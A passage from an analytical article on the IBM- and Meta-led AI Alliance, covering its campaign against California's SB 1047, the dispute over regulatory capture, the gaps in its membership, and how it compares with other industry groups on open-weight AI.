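Neither model would have been covered. But Meta would have needed only about 2.6 times as much compute to exceed the threshold, an increase that a company in its position could expect within the next generation or two of its models. IBM would have needed about 170 times as much.

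IBM also wouldn't have come under the main rules by adapting someone else's model for a client. To become the responsible developer of a covered Llama model, it would have had to use at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for fine-tuning, about 50 times what it took to train Granite from scratch. The bill could have affected IBM's cloud business, because thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* notes that large computing clusters would have had to check the identity of their biggest customers. But IBM was mostly at risk as a user of other companies' models. If Meta had stopped publishing its best models, IBM would have had less to offer clients who didn't want to pay OpenAI.

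Most of the Alliance's members were in IBM's position. A university or start-up was never going to spend $100 million on one training run, but it might well want to download the resulting model. So the Alliance's campaign protected Meta directly and nearly all the other members indirectly. Meta was the founding member that fit the Alliance's warning to New York that "leading open source model developers" would be unable to operate there.

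That overlap of interests doesn't show that Meta dictated the Alliance's positions. Meta had little need to hide behind the Alliance. *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (The Markup, 2024) reports that Meta, Google and Microsoft each sent legislators a lengthy letter about SB 1047. LeCun, who still worked at Meta, attacked the bill publicly, and Fortune (2024) listed him among its prominent critics. However, the Alliance signed the New York letter only as "The AI Alliance Association", and a footnote in its submission to the White House says the content isn't meant to reflect the views of any particular member, so outsiders can't tell who asked for these positions or whether anyone objected.

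### Who is trying to capture the regulators?

The founders reply, as Padilla and LeCun already did in 2023, that their rivals are the ones seeking regulatory capture, through what LeCun called "massive corporate lobbying". Regulation could plausibly help those rivals, because a company with a large legal department can absorb compliance costs, and a rule that discourages free models removes its cheapest competitors.

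That explanation is incomplete, because it implies that the closed laboratories should have welcomed SB 1047, the most important frontier-model bill of 2024, and OpenAI opposed it, as Meta did. In August 2024 OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate AI, to avoid a patchwork of state laws, and suggested that the bill would drive companies out of California. Wiener told reporters that the warning about companies leaving was a "tired argument", since the bill would apply to anyone offering services to Californians, wherever they were based. Anthropic criticised an early version, then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it still worried about overly broad enforcement.

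LeCun could answer that a company hoping to capture regulation would prefer federal rules it could help write, and OpenAI's letter is compatible with that. If Wiener was right to doubt that Congress would pass anything substantial soon, asking for a federal law was close to asking for none. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weak evidence for the theory, because that law applies to Anthropic itself and puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it would be a poor way to hinder small rivals. The split between open and closed companies has also blurred since then. By July 2026 Microsoft had signed a letter defending open weights alongside Meta and IBM, according to AI News' *Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, others back open-weight AI* (2026).

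A better defence of the Alliance is that people with less to gain shared some of its objections. In August 2024 Mozilla (2024) wrote to Wiener with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. They complained about vague definitions and argued that a developer can't vouch for every user, just as the maker of a word processor can't promise that nobody will type a ransom note. Mozilla and EleutherAI add independent support, but Hugging Face adds little because it is a company and a founding member of the Alliance. CalChamber (2024), which itself opposed the bill, reported that researchers across the University of California had signed a statement against it and that Representative Zoe Lofgren thought it neglected proven harms such as misinformation and discrimination in favour of hypothetical ones.

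These allies did not all want the same thing, though. Mozilla and its co-signers praised the bill's plan for a public computing cluster, thanked Wiener's staff for listening, and asked for a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance" and firmer limits on the proposed regulator. By the end of the month, the bill contained neither the phrase nor the regulator. They also feared that start-ups and universities would soon cross the compute threshold, but the $100 million minimum would have protected nearly all of them. The letter shows that someone could object to SB 1047 out of concern for open research and still help to improve it. The Alliance shared that concern, but it called for a veto a month later, when the bill was much closer to what Mozilla had asked for.

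## The charge that its membership is uneven

Most of the companies that people associated with AI in 2023 were missing from the Alliance's founding list. Ausick (2023), in *IBM (IBM), Meta Platforms (META) Are AI's Good Guys*, found none of the field's "acknowledged leaders" on it. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia, Amazon's cloud division and the large Chinese cloud companies were all absent, according to Datanami's *The IBM Meta AI Alliance Promotes Safe and Open AI Progress* (2023). Anthropic was also absent.

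The seven American companies probably still haven't joined the AI Alliance. In 2026 the Alliance showcased ten of its members on the Association's page, including Intel, Oracle and Sony, but none of the seven. If it had recruited Google or OpenAI, it would almost certainly advertise that.

Some critics say that a group without the leading laboratories can't set norms for the most advanced models. Others say that the Alliance's membership is lopsided even as a list of open AI supporters.

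### Who belongs and how they join

The Alliance grew from 57 organisations at launch to more than 140 a year later, more than 180 by June 2025 and 195 in 29 countries by February 2026. It now claims about 200. In December 2024 it promised to increase its reach tenfold in 2025. Its membership grew by about 39% over the next 14 months, though by "reach" it presumably meant more than membership.

By ITCandor's (2023) count, 27 of the 57 founders (47%) were companies: 15 AI specialists, eight IT suppliers, two chipmakers and two other commercial organisations. One of the 27 is the Cleveland Clinic, a non-profit hospital. The other 30 founders were five consortia and 25 "universities", which seem to include bodies such as CERN and NASA. Some founders were also tied to each other. IBM owns Red Hat, and the software developer Travis Oliphant had founded three of the member organisations. No similar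 count of the current members has surfaced.

An organisation needs an invitation to join the Community, but it can ask for one. According to the AI Alliance's *How does an organization apply for membership?*, it fills in an enquiry form and discusses on a web call what it could contribute. If that goes well, the Alliance invites it to apply. Staff then review the application, and the steering committee has five working days to object. The Association, by contrast, advertises "applications open" for all its current tiers. If that is accurate, a company could enter the Community by paying dues to the Association, since the Association's members belong to both.

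The Alliance looks for applicants with sympathy for its mission, resources to contribute, a perspective that adds diversity, and influence. According to the AI Alliance's *What are the criteria for an organization to be considered for membership?*, applicants should show this sympathy through open source contributions, open innovation and open standards. That wouldn't rule out Google or Microsoft, which have both released a lot of open software. The criteria don't require members to publish the weights of their best models.

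The Alliance expects members to attend regular working group meetings and contribute to a project. Members also commit to advocating open innovation to regulators and the public, according to the AI Alliance's *Open innovation in AI is essential*. The Alliance now uses the looser term "collaborator" for anyone who joins a working group, including individuals, who can't be members in their own right. The launch announcement didn't distinguish members from collaborators, so it is hard to tell how much a university such as Yale had agreed to.

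### Setting norms for the most advanced models

The analyst Andy Thurai called the launch an "attention-seeking headline" and wanted the "top ten players" in AI to join, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). Thurai had a point, because a safety norm does little good unless the companies building the riskiest systems follow it. If the Alliance had agreed in 2023 that nobody should release a model until outsiders had tested whether it could help make a biological weapon, Meta might have followed the rule for Llama, but OpenAI would have had no obligation to do so for GPT-4.

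The complaint matters less for the Alliance's technical work. In its first year the Alliance produced a catalogue of safety tools, a list of risks to test for and a public comparison of safety benchmarks, much of it for businesses that use AI in fields such as finance and health care. A hospital can use a good test for medical errors whether or not OpenAI helped write it. At the launch Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said the shared tools would help "whether models are shared openly or not".

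The Alliance was also indirectly connected to some of the absent companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that was one of the Alliance's founding members. ITCandor found the arrangement confusing. Belonging to the Partnership doesn't commit the three companies to anything the Alliance decides.

Standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are better evidence for the critics. The Alliance had made agents one of its main subjects by June 2025. That December, Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block launched the Agentic AI Foundation with backing from Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, according to Catenaa's *US Tech Firms Form Alliance to Counter China's Open-Source AI Lead* (2025). Anthropic contributed its Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools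 and data, which many developers had already adopted. OpenAI contributed a format for giving instructions to coding agents, which tens of thousands of software projects were using. The leading laboratories were willing to share standards, but did so under the Linux Foundation, a founding member of the Alliance, rather than through the Alliance itself.

The absence of these laboratories also weakens the Alliance's advice to legislators. The Alliance described its 2024 policy statements, including the one against SB 1047, as "a broad consensus of leaders" in its member organisations, but didn't say how many had agreed. Even if nearly all had, few had trained a frontier model. They knew a lot about using open models but much less about what it would cost a developer to test a frontier model or write a safety plan for it.

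### The missing supporters of openness

The AI newsletter The Batch complained in *Champion for Openness* that the Alliance lacked several organisations behind popular open models, including the makers of Mistral and GPT-Neo, whose licences were more permissive than Meta's licence for Llama 2. Apple and Google, which had released some of their work under open source licences, were missing too. The Batch was friendly overall and called the Alliance a promising way to promote openness.

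This complaint is potentially more damaging than OpenAI's absence, because the Alliance claims to speak for everyone who relies on open models and has never claimed to speak for companies with closed ones. If the developers with the most permissive licences stay outside, the Alliance's idea of openness is more likely to suit Meta.

The gap has narrowed since 2023. By December 2024, EleutherAI, which made GPT-Neo, was taking part in the Alliance's safety working group. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data and code along with its models, was taking part in its data project. Taking part doesn't require membership, so this doesn't prove that either organization had joined the Alliance. There is no similar sign that Mistral has taken part.

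The AI Alliance now says that most open-model developers are among its members, which is hard to believe. ITCandor found no organisations from mainland China among the founders, and no sign has surfaced that the main Chinese developers have joined since. The gap was modest in 2023 but is large now that the biggest open-weight model comes from Moonshot AI. American political pressure may make Chinese members impractical, but if so, the Alliance should make a smaller claim.

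The founding list also had no members from South America, Africa or Australia. A year later the Alliance had only two African members. "It's not perfect," Annunziata said in TechFinitive's *As AI Alliance celebrates its first birthday we ask IBM* (2024), adding that a major university was about to join. Since then the Alliance has added regional chapters in Asia, and its members include a digital agency of the state of Rio de Janeiro.

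Some of this growth comes through IBM. When the Alliance expanded to Indonesia in February 2026, Ciputra University was its first new member there. In IBM's *AI Alliance Announces Expansion to Indonesia* (2026), the university said it hoped to strengthen an AI syllabus based on IBM's training programme. That is a good reason to join, but it isn't evidence that the university supports the Alliance's views on open models or frontier rules.

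### Why the companies were absent

The simplest explanation is that the absent companies sold closed models, so joining a campaign for openness would have been awkward for them. Weiss reported that OpenAI, Google and Amazon didn't let researchers fully download their models, and that the big companies cited competition and safety. But this explanation doesn't cover Nvidia, which makes most of its money from chips, or Apple, which sells phones and computers.

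ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* suggested that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI may also have seen no need for a second group, because they had founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced models. But a company can belong to both, and Meta stayed in the Alliance after it joined the Forum, along with Amazon, in May 2024.

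The best explanation is that the founders created the Alliance to compete with these companies. Gil came close to saying so when he complained about the attention paid to a few institutions and then told Weiss that "this field is much, much larger than that". A group that exists to make this point has little reason to recruit those institutions. New Street Research interpreted the launch similarly. IDC's Ritu Jyoti thought the Alliance would offer alternatives to the public cloud, which also suggests rivalry, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest public cloud suppliers.

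Rivalry also explains Nvidia's absence. ITCandor interpreted the Alliance's hardware aim as promoting chips from Intel and AMD, both founding members. Nvidia led that market and had the most to lose. Nvidia staff did attend the Tapestry workshop in May 2026, however, so the Alliance hasn't treated the company as an enemy. Apple's absence remains unexplained. Rivalry doesn't explain the absence of Mistral or EleutherAI either, but the founders may not have asked them to join.

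The public record doesn't show whether IBM and Meta invited any of the absent companies. Neither ITPro nor Weiss quoted one of them explaining its decision, and the launch announcement didn't mention them. Membership is by invitation, so Google's absence could be its own choice or the result of IBM and Meta not inviting it. When TechFinitive asked Annunziata in December 2024 which organisation he would most like to recruit, he chose one from government, not an AI laboratory.

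### More than two camps

In December 2023, the dispute over open models was roughly a fight between two camps, the Alliance and the closed laboratories. By July 2026 it no longer was, though people often describe it that way.

That month Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and IBM signed "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", a letter in defence of open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed late and Anthropic did not sign, according to The Next Web. So three of the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum signed the same letter as the two founders of the Alliance, though signing did not require Google or OpenAI to release anything.

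On 27 July, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which is separate from the AI Alliance despite the similar name. Its members plan to build and share open tools for securing AI agents and repairing software vulnerabilities. StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* reported that Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Dell joined, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not. Meta was also absent.

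| Company | AI Alliance at launch | Frontier Model Forum by mid-2024 | July 2026 letter | Open Secure AI Alliance at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Google | No | Yes | Late | No |
| OpenAI | No | Yes | Late | No |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | No | No |

No two of these groups have the same members. Microsoft sided with IBM twice in one week, although it has apparently never joined the AI Alliance. Anthropic looks like the firmest opponent of openness, but it gave the Agentic AI Foundation one of its most widely used standards. The Next Web remarked that OpenAI would sign a letter but wouldn't join an organisation that ships open tools. That remark is unfair for the same reason.

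Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) offered a better guide to a company's position, which is how the company makes money. Nvidia can sell chips to people who run any kind of model, while Anthropic and OpenAI depend much more on selling access to their own. The Open Secure AI Alliance doesn't oppose closed models, and Nvidia wrote at the alliance's launch that the world needs both open and closed ones.

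Meta's absence from Nvidia's group shows the risk of reading too much into a membership list. Callahan wrote in Forkast that Meta and the three closed laboratories had "declined" to join, but other reports said only that companies were not on the list. Meta had just signed the letter on open weights, so its absence can hardly mean that it opposed open weights. The same caution applies to the companies missing from the AI Alliance in 2023.

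These newer groups create a different problem for the AI Alliance, which in 2023 could plausibly present itself as the industry's main advocate for open AI. Legislators can now hear that case from Nvidia and Microsoft, which are larger than any Alliance member and have apparently never needed to join.
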